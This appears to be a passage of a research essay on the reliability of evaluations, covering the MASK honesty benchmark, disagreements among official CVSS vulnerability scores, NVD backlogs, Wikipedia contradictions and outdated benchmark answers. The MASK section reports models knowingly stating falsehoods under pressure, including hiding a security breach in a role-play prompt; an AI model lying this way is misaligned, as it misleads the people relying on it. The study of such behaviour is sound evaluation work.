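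The table shows percentage results for five of the models. The first was released in February 2025, and the last three and Grok 2 were released in 2024.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Evaded or had no belief | Honesty score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 73.4 | 82.2 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 55.5 | 78.6 |
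| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.8 | 53.5 | 25.7 | 46.5 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 86.9 | 23.0 |

Llama 3.2-1B, a very small model, has the best honesty score here and the worst accuracy. It scored well on honesty mainly because it evaded questions or had no consistent belief. MASK counts neither as a lie, so an honesty score should be reported with the evasion rate. When Llama did take a clear position that the evaluators could compare with a belief, it lied about half the time, compared with 36% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

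The same problem affects the best-known finding in the paper. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). Part of the fall occurs because larger models more often have consistent beliefs to contradict. When Ren and colleagues left out examples without a belief, the negative correlation weakened, and it disappeared in a stricter version that ran each pressure prompt ten times. The results support the claim that greater scale did not make these models more honest, but they are much weaker evidence that it made them less honest.

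Two checks suggest the labels are mostly sound. Human labels for 150 examples agreed with the automatic result 86.4% of the time. In a follow-up without the pressure, the researchers also asked GPT-4o whether its earlier answer had been true, and its replies matched the MASK label 83.6% of the time.

### Later scores and changed rules

Newer models have scored much higher. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses a private set of 500 examples, shows honesty scores from about 42% to 96%. Evasions and missing beliefs make up roughly 25% to 35% of answers. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic report from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.3%. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 88.3% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only about 45% for the Code World Model, a programming model.

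Progress has not been steady. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, found the model less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to say something it knew was false when it judged the falsehood fairly harmless.

Developers can also change honesty without adding knowledge. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised Llama 3.3-70B's MASK score from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, depending on the method, by adjusting the model's internal signals while it wrote. This is good evidence that MASK measures something other than how many facts a model knows.

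Scores from the AI company xAI show why the marking rules matter. xAI's safety framework set a limit of 50% dishonesty on MASK, but its coding model Grok Code Fast 1 then scored 71.9%, according to the critical commentary *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports dishonesty of only 1.90% for Grok 4.6 and 0.67% for Grok 4.5. These later figures come from "MASK-Rectified", which does not count a false statement as a lie when the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role. Both the models and the rules differ, so these scores don't show how much of the fall is a real improvement.

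### Role-play and changed beliefs

There is a serious argument for xAI's change. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a MASK example in which the model plays a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the US president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK would label the reply dishonest, but Smith and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, doubt the model was trying to deceive anyone.

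They tested this by asking Google models whether prompts looked like ones they would get in real use. Most of the models found most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. The researchers concede that such questions may themselves make a model suspicious, so the results don't prove that the model had noticed the fiction while playing the part.

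A prompt may also change the belief it is meant to test. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival Chinese model, it kept claiming to be Qwen even when questioned. With MASK prompts, it almost always went back to calling itself Gemini when told to stop role-playing. If the Qwen prompt changed what the model believed, its false statement was a mistake rather than a lie, and its answers in a neutral conversation would be the wrong standard for judging whether it lied. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by excluding prompts that offer new evidence, but they can't directly observe whether a belief has changed.

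These objections weaken claims about a model's intentions more than claims about its behaviour. A customer who asks a company's chatbot about a breach can be misled whether the model is lying or playing the role its instructions assign. The evaluator can report that the model stated one thing under pressure and another without it, and treat intent as a separate question. Evaluators also shouldn't generalise too far from high MASK scores. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK scores with their success as impostors in a social deception game. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did well on MASK but were about average as impostors, and the study draws no general link between MASK scores and success as an impostor.

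For severity scores, the largest gap is that MASK leaves out widely debated facts and counts only explicit falsehoods, not the withholding of true information. A model that knows both official scores for CVE-2021-42141, 7.5 and 9.8, could reassure a worried customer by quoting only the 7.5. That answer would be true and correctly sourced, so the evaluator would need to ask neutrally for all the official scores and check whether the model had omitted the 9.8 under pressure.

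## Do official scores differ by mistake or by judgement?

How evaluators should mark contested items depends on why the official scores differ. If most differences are slips, evaluators should correct them before testing any model. If most are defensible judgements, correcting them only replaces one sound answer with another, and it makes more sense to accept several. The evidence so far favours missing information and different assumptions over plain mistakes, but nobody has measured how much each cause contributes, and many records involve more than one.

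### How often scores differ, and on which metrics

Zhang and colleagues made the largest comparison, covering 44,180 vulnerabilities for which both the NVD and a CNA had published CVSS v3.1 vectors up to January 2025. They counted the metrics on which each pair of vectors differed, then took the median for each CNA. The median was at least one for 194 of 266 CNAs (73%), which means the NVD disagreed with each of those CNAs on at least half of the records they shared.

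In the 73% figure, a CNA with a handful of records has the same weight as one with thousands. Counting by record instead, using the data behind the researchers' regressions, I found that the final scores differed for 26,931 of 43,997 records, or about 61%.

The researchers also published counts for 20 large CNAs, which share 33,831 records with the NVD. The table totals these counts with and without VulDB, a vulnerability database that issues CVE records and typically differs from the NVD on three of the eight metrics.

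| Metric | Records that differ, all 20 CNAs | Without VulDB |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 25.8% | 16.6% |
| Availability | 23.3% | 17.2% |
| Integrity | 22.3% | 16.6% |
| Privileges Required | 18.0% | 13.0% |
| Scope | 13.9% | 12.4% |
| Attack Complexity | 10.9% | 12.2% |
| User Interaction | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| Attack Vector | 5.4% | 4.5% |

Zhang and colleagues name Attack Complexity, User Interaction and the three kinds of harm as the main points of dispute. The counts of disagreements support this for harm, but Attack Complexity and User Interaction differ no more often than Privileges Required and Scope. The paper's conclusion about Attack Complexity and User Interaction comes mainly from regressions, which measure how strongly disagreement depends on the type of CNA, not how common it is.

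Official scores seem to differ mostly because organisations follow their own scoring rules. Careless slips would be spread fairly evenly over metrics and organisations, but these differences are concentrated in particular metrics for each organisation. Wordfence, a company that protects WordPress websites, differed from the NVD on User Interaction in 957 of 2,132 records (45%), but on Attack Vector in only two. Intel differed on Attack Complexity in half of its 540 records and on Attack Vector in one. VulDB differed on Confidentiality 82% of the time and on Attack Complexity less than 3%. An organisation's rule can still be wrong if it contradicts the CVSS specification, but then every record it affects is wrong in the same way.

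Models can reproduce these scoring habits. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt CVSS-BERT, a 2021 model that predicts the eight metrics from a description, and tested it on each CNA's scores separately. They removed identical descriptions from the training data so that the model could not reproduce memorized answers. Its accuracy fell from one CNA to the next, and on Wordfence's User Interaction values it fell by about 40 points. That drop is close to the rate at which Wordfence and the NVD disagree on this metric, which is 45% of records. A model that always reproduced the NVD's value would therefore match Wordfence on only 55% of records, so the drop is little evidence of how well the model assesses the flaws themselves.

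Croft, Babar and Li (2021), in *An Investigation into Inconsistency of Software Vulnerability Severity across Data Sources*, found a related effect in ten years of data on the Firefox browser. They trained models to predict severity and scored them with a correlation where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models given the NVD's descriptions scored 0.217 with the NVD's ratings as labels, but 0.086 with ratings from Mozilla, which makes Firefox. The worst combination cut performance by 77%. But models given Mozilla's descriptions did 44% better with the NVD's ratings than with Mozilla's own. All the models were weak, so these large percentages reflect small changes in correlation.

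### Who scores, and who scores first

Using a regression, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the odds of disagreement were about eight times as high when the CNA published its score before the NVD did. The odds are the chance that two vectors differ divided by the chance that they match, so an eightfold rise would turn a 20% chance of disagreement into 67%.

Copying may explain part of this. A CNA that publishes after the NVD can adopt the NVD's vector, so the two agree although only one made a judgement. The effect also varies by type of CNA. Adding up the published coefficients gives a rise of about 2.7 times for software vendors, 1.2 times for security researchers and nearly ten times for open-source projects. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the NVD tends to trust vendors and researchers who publish first.

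When the NVD scored first, researchers had nearly ten times the odds of disagreeing with it that other CNAs had. Vendors and national response teams had a little under twice the odds, and hosted services about a fifth. For records where the scores differed, Zhang and colleagues report that vendors scored 1.2 points higher than the NVD and researchers 1.1 points lower. But these coefficients compare one type of CNA with the others. To compare a type with the NVD, one has to add the regression's constant, which is −1.48:

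- Vendor: −1.48 + 1.19 = −0.29
- Researcher: −1.48 − 1.11 = −2.59

Each extra word in a description raises both figures by 0.002 points. On this reading, vendors score about the same as the NVD or slightly lower, and researchers score much lower. This fits what NVD analysts said in interviews about sometimes having to assume the worst case when key information is missing. However, the regression explains only about 12% of the variation in the gaps.

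### Eight causes of divergence

Statistics can show that scores differ systematically, but not why. Zhang and colleagues therefore took their results to the NVD, six CNAs and seven other experts. They grouped the explanations into eight causes, which they illustrated with 12 records. The table sorts the causes by the type of error involved, if any.

| Kind | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Someone sent wrong or incomplete data to the CVE system | CVE-2021-1471 and CVE-2022-20955, whose NVD descriptions do not match the original advisories |
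| Missing information | The description lacks the details needed to choose a value | CVE-2020-1227, CVE-2020-16945 and CVE-2022-21830 |
| Missing information | The CNA knows things that the NVD does not | CVE-2020-3393 and CVE-2025-20270 |
| Missing information | The CNA explains only its unusual choices | CVE-2024-28907 and CVE-2024-30007 |
| Missing information | Identical descriptions hide different weakness types or products | The same two records, which have different weakness types |
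| Different assumptions | A supplier's default settings make the attack harder | CVE-2019-5736, the runC flaw |
| Different assumptions | One record covers several attacks, and scorers choose or combine them differently | CVE-2024-20509 |
| Ambiguous rules | The CVSS specification allows more than one reading | CVE-2019-5736 again, on Attack Complexity |

CVE-2024-20509 is the clearest case of different assumptions. An attacker can exploit it through a race condition, which depends on the timing of two operations and so has High Attack Complexity, or through an easier route with Low Attack Complexity. One CNA told the researchers about a similar flaw, where the easier route only interrupted service. The CNA scored the most harmful route, but other organisations may combine features of both. More facts about the flaw would not settle which practice is better.

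Disagreements caused by missing information are different, because more facts could settle them. The NVD's analyst may reason well from a sparse description and still choose the wrong value for the flaw. The CNA may know something that supports another value, but nobody outside can check it. This is still legitimate disagreement, but if the missing facts were published, one of the two values would count as an error.

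A mistake in the reference answer doesn't always mean the analyst misjudged something. In the cases the CNA described, the NVD could base a sound assessment on inaccurate data.

Eleven of the 12 records involve at least one kind of missing information, and only two involve a mistake. These proportions don't show how common each cause is, because the researchers picked the records as illustrations. The explanations also came largely from the organisations whose scores were in question, which had little reason to volunteer their own errors. In the invitation e-mail, the researchers told them that "there is no right or wrong but just different reasons". This probably encouraged replies, but it may have discouraged admissions of error.

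A thin description can lead scorers to disagree, but it doesn't always. For Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847), a flaw in Linux, the NVD, SUSE and CISA all published the same vector, which scores 7.8. Two analysts who had carried out the attack chose the same vector, although they found the description short of detail on Attack Complexity and unclear on User Interaction.

### The NVD's reasons for departing from GitHub's scores

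The NVD's explanations are better evidence than interviews because its analysts wrote them about particular metrics. When the NVD announced its comparison reports, it promised to briefly explain any difference between its values and a CNA's. The NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 09/06/2025* (2025) covers 40 of GitHub's records. The two organisations agreed on 245 of 320 metric values (76.6%), but they agreed on all eight metrics for only five records.

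Most of the explanations concern something the analyst did not find. Of the 72 given for the first 38 records, 51 are of this kind, such as "User Interaction not identified" or "No limiting factors for availability listed". CVE-2025-46559 has five of them:

| Metric | GitHub | NVD | The NVD's reason, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Complexity | High | Low | No special condition found |
| Privileges Required | Low | None | No need for privileges found |
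| User Interaction | Required | None | No user interaction found |
| Confidentiality | Low | High | No limit on the harm found |
| Integrity | High | None | No harm to integrity found |

The two organisations agree on the other three metrics, and the vectors score 5.4 (Medium) for GitHub and 7.5 (High) for the NVD. The five reasons show how the NVD fills gaps, but none of them shows that GitHub was wrong. The NVD chooses High when it finds a kind of harm and no limit on it, and None when it finds no harm of that kind. An analyst with access to the software's developers might know that the attacker needs an account, or that the flaw leaks only trivial data, and so choose GitHub's values.

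Other explanations involve a fact that GitHub may have missed. For CVE-2024-32477, GitHub rated Attack Complexity as Low, and the NVD changed it to High after identifying a race condition. If the race condition exists, GitHub's value looks like a mistake, although an analyst could argue about how hard the race is to win.

Forty records are too few to track changes in agreement. The match with GitHub was 78.1% in the NVD's report of 23 June 2026 and 83.4% in its report of 15 July 2026. Zhang and colleagues' counts for GitHub's 5,441 shared records give a match of 81.4%.

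Some differences involve no judgement. RogoLabs' *Methodology* describes a project that compares the NVD's scores with those in GitHub's advisory database. About 8% of the conflicts are gaps of exactly 0.1, which software can produce by rounding the same vector differently. In another 7% or so, the "NVD score" is a CNA's score that the NVD passed on without analysing the flaw. But RogoLabs' *How They Disagree* finds that the two databases tend to differ in a consistent direction on individual metrics, which random error would not produce.

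### Different scores for identical descriptions

Scoring two identically described flaws differently might seem like a mistake. Zhang and colleagues checked for such differences by grouping records with the same text. Microsoft gave conflicting vectors in 207 of the 291 groups, and the NVD did so in 160. In one pair, Microsoft rated one flaw Medium and the other Critical.

Many of these groups contain different flaws. Microsoft writes descriptions from templates, so CVE-2024-28907 and CVE-2024-30007 share a description even though one concerns file link handling and the other privilege management. When the researchers also required the same weakness type and product, Microsoft's conflicting groups fell to 75 of 159, and the NVD's to 62. The remaining conflicts could still reflect differences that the records don't mention.

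Cisco's records show the effect of inside knowledge, or at least of consistent practice. Cisco gave conflicting vectors in only eight of 138 groups, compared with 61 for the NVD. With the stricter matching, Cisco did so in four of 41 groups and the NVD in nine.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *The Flaw Within* (2023), also compared descriptions that mean the same thing in different words. Zhang, Cai and colleagues grouped 124,034 NVD records by the meaning of the description and the type of vulnerability. They then used software to extract details that affect severity, such as whether the attacker needs an account, and required those to match too. They found conflicting scores in 1,574 groups, which contain 12,866 records, or about 10% of the total.

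The total of 12,866 includes every record in each inconsistent group, not only the wrong scores. A group counts as inconsistent if a single record differs from the rest. The groups average eight records, so one wrong score in each would account for the whole finding. The detection method also makes errors. It was right on 79.4% of 1,000 records that the researchers had sorted by hand.

The study includes two cross-site scripting flaws, CVE-2020-3406 and CVE-2020-3591, which let an attacker run a script in someone else's browser. Their descriptions are identical and involve persuading a user to click a link. The first is correctly scored User Interaction: Required, but the second is scored None. The researchers reasonably treat this as a human error, since the score contradicts the description.

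In the other case, three flaws in a Hewlett Packard Enterprise backup product share a one-sentence description of remote code execution but have scores of 9.8, 7.5 and 5.5. The original advisories show that the scores are right. CVE-2017-5807 lets a remote attacker run code, CVE-2017-5808 only interrupts service, and CVE-2017-5809 requires local access. The researchers suspect that someone copied the first description into the other two records.

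An evaluator who trusted the descriptions would replace two accurate scores with wrong ones. Taking the majority value for each metric would be worse, because the resulting vector scores 9.1 and fits none of the three flaws. A model that read "remote code execution" and answered 9.8 each time would lose marks on two records because it relied on the description.

Score differences between duplicate records are harder to excuse, because both records describe the same bug. Croft and colleagues found eight Firefox flaws that had more than one CVE identifier, and in five of them the NVD's scores differed between the duplicates. CVE-2016-1953 and CVE-2016-2805 come from the same bug report, yet the NVD rated one Medium and the other Critical. Eight cases are too few to establish a rate.

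### The same analyst, nine months later

Official scores could also differ because analysts are inconsistent. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to each score four flaws from written descriptions. The researchers chose common types of flaw that experts had argued about, and compared the answers with FIRST's published examples.

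| Flaw | Metric | Answers | FIRST's guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious web content in Google Chrome | Attack Vector | About 70% Network, 30% Local | Network |
| Malicious document in Adobe Acrobat | Attack Vector | About 60% Local, 40% Network | Local |
| Cross-site scripting through a link | User Interaction | 76% Required | Required |
| Cross-site scripting stored on a website | User Interaction | 58% Required | Required |

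The stored script runs whenever someone visits the page, so many participants thought the victim didn't need to do anything. In FIRST's examples, the visit itself counts as user interaction. If a CNA adopted the opposite view as policy, its scores would repeatedly differ from those of a database that follows FIRST, even if its analysts made no mistakes.

Scope ratings were worse. One participant wrote that "if you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses". For each of five flaws, about 60% of participants chose Unchanged and 40% chose Changed, although FIRST's guidance supports Changed for two of the flaws and Unchanged for the other three.

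Whether these answers are mistakes or the result of ambiguous rules depends on how much of the guidance we expect analysts to read. FIRST spreads its guidance over three documents, and 30% of participants had never consulted them. Those who used the documents while scoring did better, but years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference. For Acrobat, the guidance is hard to apply because one passage recommends Local, while another recommends Network if the victim could open the file either locally or over a network.

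Nine months later, 59 participants scored two of their original flaws again, and 68% changed the severity level of at least one. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 changed level, 27 upwards and 24 downwards. The descriptions were the same, so new information about the flaws can't explain the changes. With a near-even split, there is also no sign that participants had become stricter or more lenient.

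Two of the four repeated items were minor weaknesses that some participants did not regard as vulnerabilities. But participants changed their ratings of the other two about as often, in 25 of 59 cases. The rate for official scores is probably lower, since Wunder and colleagues chose difficult items and many organisations have a second person review each score. Still, if one person can give two answers to the same question, two organisations can disagree even when they share the same information, assumptions and rules. It is hard to call that a considered disagreement, because either side might have answered differently on another day.

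### The reported improvement since 2025

Zhang and colleagues report that official scores have drawn closer together. Between February 2025 and March 2026, only 27 of 174 CNAs (16%) differed from the NVD by a median of at least one metric, compared with 48% before. They credit better descriptions for part of the change. The share of descriptions with ten words or fewer fell from over 20% to 2.4%.

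The share of CNAs with a typical difference is 73% when only records scored by both sources are counted. It falls to the 48% given earlier when the count also includes records scored only by the CNA and treats them as cases of agreement. The researchers chose this broader count because people who download the data often assume that the NVD has approved the CNA's score. It added 27,942 records up to January 2025, and no scores changed.

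The same assumption could produce much of the later fall. Suppose a CNA publishes 100 records and the NVD disagrees with the CNA on every record it scores. If the NVD scores 60 of them, the median difference is at least one metric. If it scores only 40, the 60 unscored records count as perfect agreement and the median drops to zero. The NVD had a backlog in this period, so it may well have scored a smaller share of many CNAs' records.

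VulDB's results support this suspicion. Its median difference stayed at three metrics, which is possible only if the NVD kept scoring at least half of VulDB's records and disagreeing about them. The evidence on descriptions is also mixed, since identical descriptions of 10 to 30 words received conflicting scores more often after January 2025 than before. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may overstate agreement. Comparing only records that both sources had scored would show how much of the improvement is real, but they give no such figure for the later period.

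### Contradictions in Wikipedia

Like vulnerability databases, Wikipedia sometimes contradicts itself, and many factuality tests take their reference answers from it. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 facts at random from a copy of the English edition dated 1 November 2024. An AI system searched the rest of the encyclopedia for conflicting passages and flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed that 23 of them were contradicted elsewhere.

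That is 3.3%, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%. The researchers call it a lower bound on contradictions because the system may have missed some. It isn't a lower bound on false statements, since a true fact can conflict with an error elsewhere. It also leaves out errors that no other passage contradicts.

The contradictions carry over into tests built on Wikipedia. AmbigQA is meant to give each clarified question a single answer, but 4.0% of its examples conflict with something else in Wikipedia. So do 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported in FEVEROUS, which tests whether a model can check claims against Wikipedia. One such claim is that François de Bourbon-Montpensier was born in 1492 and received the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. A table elsewhere in Wikipedia dates the title to 1492. A model that found the table first could reasonably reject the claim, and the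 test would mark it wrong.

Mistakes seem to explain more of the contradictions in Wikipedia than of the disagreements in severity scoring. Semnani and colleagues sorted 331 contradictions by type and found that 54.7% were conflicting numbers, including many dates and quantities that were off by one. Another 10.6% came from different definitions of the same term, where both passages may be right. The set came from a search for likely contradictions, so these shares may not hold for Wikipedia as a whole. But most of these conflicts have an answer that an editor could find in the original sources, which is often not true of disagreements over severity scores.

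## Was the answer wrong, or was the record out of date?

Sometimes a model's answer and the reference answer differ only because they come from different dates. The official record may have changed since the evaluator copied it, or since the model's developer collected the training data. If the evaluator knows the dates, these mismatches are often easier to explain than differences of judgement. They have become harder to explain for vulnerability data since 2024, because the NVD has fallen far behind and no longer tries to keep every record current.

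### How the NVD fell behind

The NVD's analysts are contractors, and until early 2024 they generally kept up with new records. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) describes what went wrong. NIST had known since July 2022 that its contractor would be ineligible for the next renewal, because a larger company had bought it and the contract was reserved for small businesses. CISA, which had paid about half of the NVD's costs in fiscal year 2023, did not renew its funding. The contract lapsed in February 2024 and enrichment almost stopped. NIST awarded a new contract in May but did not have a fully trained team until November.

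NIST said it would clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. The inspectors calculated that this would have required processing about 6,200 records a month, but through the end of 2025 the NVD never processed more than 5,000 in a month. The backlog grew from about 13,000 records in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025, even though NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. NIST reports that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that in the first three months of 2026 they were almost a third higher than a year before.

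On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every vulnerability record. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* lists three kinds of record that still have priority: those for flaws that attackers are already using, as listed in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue; those for flaws in software that the US federal government uses; and those for flaws in "critical software", which a 2021 executive order defines to include programs that run with elevated privileges or control access to data. NIST labels other new records "Not Scheduled", and it gave the same label to the whole backlog from before March 2026.

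Under the policy, NVD analysts now add a score if nobody else has supplied one, if they notice that the existing score conflicts with the CVSS guidelines or the public evidence, or if a user asks. They used to re-analyse every record that changed after enrichment, but now do so only on request or when they know of a change that materially affects their data.

### Delays and volumes

Sonatype, which sells tools for managing open-source software, measured how long the NVD took to score flaws in such software after their public disclosure in 2025. The average was six weeks, and some flaws waited more than 50 weeks, according to Expert Insights' *Research Reveals Major Flaws In CVE Program* (2025). The NVD had not scored 64% of that year's flaws. The average can include only flaws that the NVD eventually scored, so it understates the typical wait. Sonatype also has a commercial interest in showing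 gaps in free data.

The inspectors have no such interest. They examined the most urgent cases, 226 flaws that CISA added to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities between February 2024 and December 2025, before the NVD had analysed them. For 34% of them, the NVD took more than one weekday. NIST has since set a target of one business day for flaws in that catalogue.

The number of new records has grown much faster than forecast. In the spring, Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quoted forecasts of 50,000 and 70,135 for 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had already counted 100,222 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. Even if the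 NVD matches its 2025 output, the highest it has achieved, it will enrich fewer than half as many records as arrive this year.

NIST is looking to automation for a solution. In August it asked the public how to modernize the NVD, with comments due by 13 October (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). A page it created the same month announces a webinar on early results from a new tool at the NVD (NIST, 2026).

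### Missing, stale and single scores

Evaluators like to use new vulnerabilities because a model can't have memorized their scores. But new records are the least likely to have an NVD score, and those that do have one come disproportionately from the priority groups. A test built on recent NVD scores will therefore overrepresent exploited flaws and software used by the US government. CNAs' scores can fill many of the gaps, but the answer key will then reflect each CNA's scoring habits. A missing score also doesn't mean that a flaw is minor, since NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws.

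Stale scores are harder to spot. Suppose a supplier publishes a vague description of a flaw, and the NVD assumes that the attacker needs no account and scores it 9.8. The supplier later adds that the attacker must already be an administrator. With Privileges Required changed from None to High, the calculation becomes:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.27 × 0.85 = 1.235
- Base score = Roundup(5.873 + 1.235) = 7.2

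Unless NIST notices that the change matters or someone asks for a review, the NVD's score may stay at 9.8. If it does, an evaluator who downloads the record gets the new description with the old vector. A model that reads the description correctly and answers 7.2 will be 2.6 points off the reference.

The NVD does label such records "Modified After Enrichment". According to NIST's *Vulnerability Status*, this means the record has changed since the NVD finished with it, the NVD's data may need amending, and nobody routinely checks. There are probably many of these records. Jericho (2026), in *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger's Enriched Vulnerability*, tracked the NVD's public dashboard after the new policy began. The number of "Not Scheduled" records fell from 123,755 on 15 April to 46,788 on 7 May, mostly in drops of nearly 20,000, and Jericho asked where they had gone. NIST had announced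 that it would move records it had deferred in 2025 to "Modified After Enrichment" in batches, which probably explains most of the fall. If these moves explain all of it, about 77,000 records carry NVD data that may no longer fit them.

Those 77,000 status changes involved no new facts about the flaws, so an evaluator who treated a status change as a revision would be misled. The NVD's programming interface also keeps the old names, which can mislead anyone who downloads the data automatically. It calls "Not Scheduled" records "Deferred" and "Modified After Enrichment" records "Modified". An evaluator can still use the "Modified" label to find doubtful records, then either set them aside or check whether their descriptions changed after the NVD scored them.

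The loss of second scores is the consequence most likely to go unnoticed. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General had urged NIST to do less scoring, estimating that NIST could put about $800,000 to better use over two years. To support its case, it ran a small experiment in which three of its cybersecurity specialists scored 69 flaws. Two specialists scored each flaw, and they chose the same vector for only eight (12%). The inspectors concluded that a score depends on who produces it and what they know, so analysts' time is better spent elsewhere once a score exists. But the same result gives an evaluator a reason to want the second score, because a single score doesn't show how far another competent scorer might have differed. The experiment probably overstates disagreement among official scorers, since NVD analysts train for several months and have their work checked.

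A record with only one score may still be contested. The apparent fall in disagreement since 2025 may already be partly due to records that the NVD never scored. Comparing only the records with two scores will also become less reliable. The NVD now adds a second score partly because an analyst thinks the first is unsupported, so records with two scores will increasingly tend to be the ones where the scores disagree. The disagreement rate among them could rise even as the number of visible disagreements falls.

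### Old answers in general factuality tests

Tests of general knowledge have the same problem. One question in SelfAware, a test released in 2023, asks for the world's most populous country, and the reference answer is still China. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often reference answers are out of date in five popular tests. The researchers used a model to pick out time-sensitive questions, which have a checkable answer that can change. On 18 and 19 July 2025 they searched the web for the current answers and compared them with the reference answers and with the answers of eight models from 2023 and 2024.

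For each time-sensitive question, let y be the reference answer, y* the current answer from the web, and ŷ the model's answer. The three measures are:

- Dataset Drift Score = share of questions where y ≠ y*
- Evaluation Misleading Rate = share where ŷ = y* and ŷ ≠ y
- Temporal Alignment Gap = (share where ŷ = y*) − (share where ŷ = y)

The Dataset Drift Score describes only the test. The Evaluation Misleading Rate measures how often a model loses a mark for being up to date. A positive Temporal Alignment Gap means the model agrees more often with the current answers than with the reference answers.

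| Test (year) | Time-sensitive questions | Dataset Drift Score | Outdated share of the whole test | Evaluation Misleading Rate, eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.22% | 37.05% | 0.8% | 9.2% to 19.9% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.76% | 63.78% | 8.8% | 7.6% to 17.1% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.19% | 24.19% | 2.5% | 9.5% to 24.1% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.58% | 36.88% | 7.2% | 8.1% to 23.1% |
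| SelfAware (2023) | 11.15% | 28.26% | 3.2% | 10.5% to 22.5% |

The drift scores, which range from 24% to 64%, are percentages of the time-sensitive questions only. Multiplying each score by the share of that test's questions that are time-sensitive gives the fourth column, the percentage of all the test's answers that are out of date. No test exceeds 9%.

The lowest and highest drift scores are also doubtful, because they conflict with other results in the paper. On BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the current answer on 77.78% of the time-sensitive questions and with the reference answer on 73.33%. These add up to 151.11%, so it must have agreed with both answers on at least 51.11% of the questions. The two answers could therefore differ on at most 48.89%, well below the drift score of 63.78%. On Natural Questions, the drift score looks too low. GPT-4o-mini agreed with exactly one of the two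 answers on about 35% of questions, which should happen only where the two differ. Both doubtful scores match, to two decimal places, the share of current answers that another model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave on the same test, so someone may have copied them from the wrong table. The other three scores, from 28% to 37%, fit the rest of the data much better.

Even those are probably too high. Three people checked 105 of the answers from the web search and found 89.52% of them accurate. When the search returns a wrong answer and the reference is still right, the two differ and the question counts as outdated. If search errors are equally common on all questions and never happen to match the reference, the true drift d for TriviaQA follows from:

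37.05% = d + (1 − d) × 10.48%

This gives 29.7%. The same correction lowers SelfAware from 28.3% to 19.9%. The correction could be too large if the search tended to find old pages that repeat the old answer, because those errors hide drift. The Dataset Drift Score also can't distinguish a reference that has gone out of date from one that was wrong from the start, since it compares only the reference and the current answer.

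An outdated test can also give models marks they don't deserve. The Evaluation Misleading Rate leaves these out, but subtracting the Temporal Alignment Gap from it recovers them:

Evaluation Misleading Rate − Temporal Alignment Gap = share where ŷ = y and ŷ ≠ y*

On TriviaQA, GPT-4o-mini had an Evaluation Misleading Rate of 19.92% and a Temporal Alignment Gap of 7.57 points. It therefore lost marks for current answers on about 20% of the time-sensitive questions and gained marks for outdated answers on about 12%. Jiang and colleagues use each measure to adjust a model's overall accuracy. On TruthfulQA, adjusting for the gap would add 3.1 points to GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, and adjusting for the misleading rate would add 4.5. The smaller figure is fairer because it also removes the marks gained for outdated answers.

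### A test with three dates

To find the cause of a mismatch, an evaluator needs three dates: the date the question asks about, the date the evaluator copied the reference answer, and the date the model's information ends.

AthenaBench's reference score for the flaw CVE-2025-3484 was 7.8, but the later audit of cybersecurity tests found 9.8 in the official sources. Suppose the NVD once listed 7.8 and changed it to 9.8 on 1 September 2025, and the test question is what score the NVD lists.

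| Question asks about | Reference copied | Model's information ends | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | August 2025 (7.8) | October 2025 (answers 9.8) | The reference is out of date and the model is right |
| December 2025 | November 2025 (9.8) | August 2025 (answers 7.8) | The model is out of date |
| December 2025 | August 2025 (7.8) | August 2025 (answers 7.8) | Both are out of date, so the model gets an undeserved mark |
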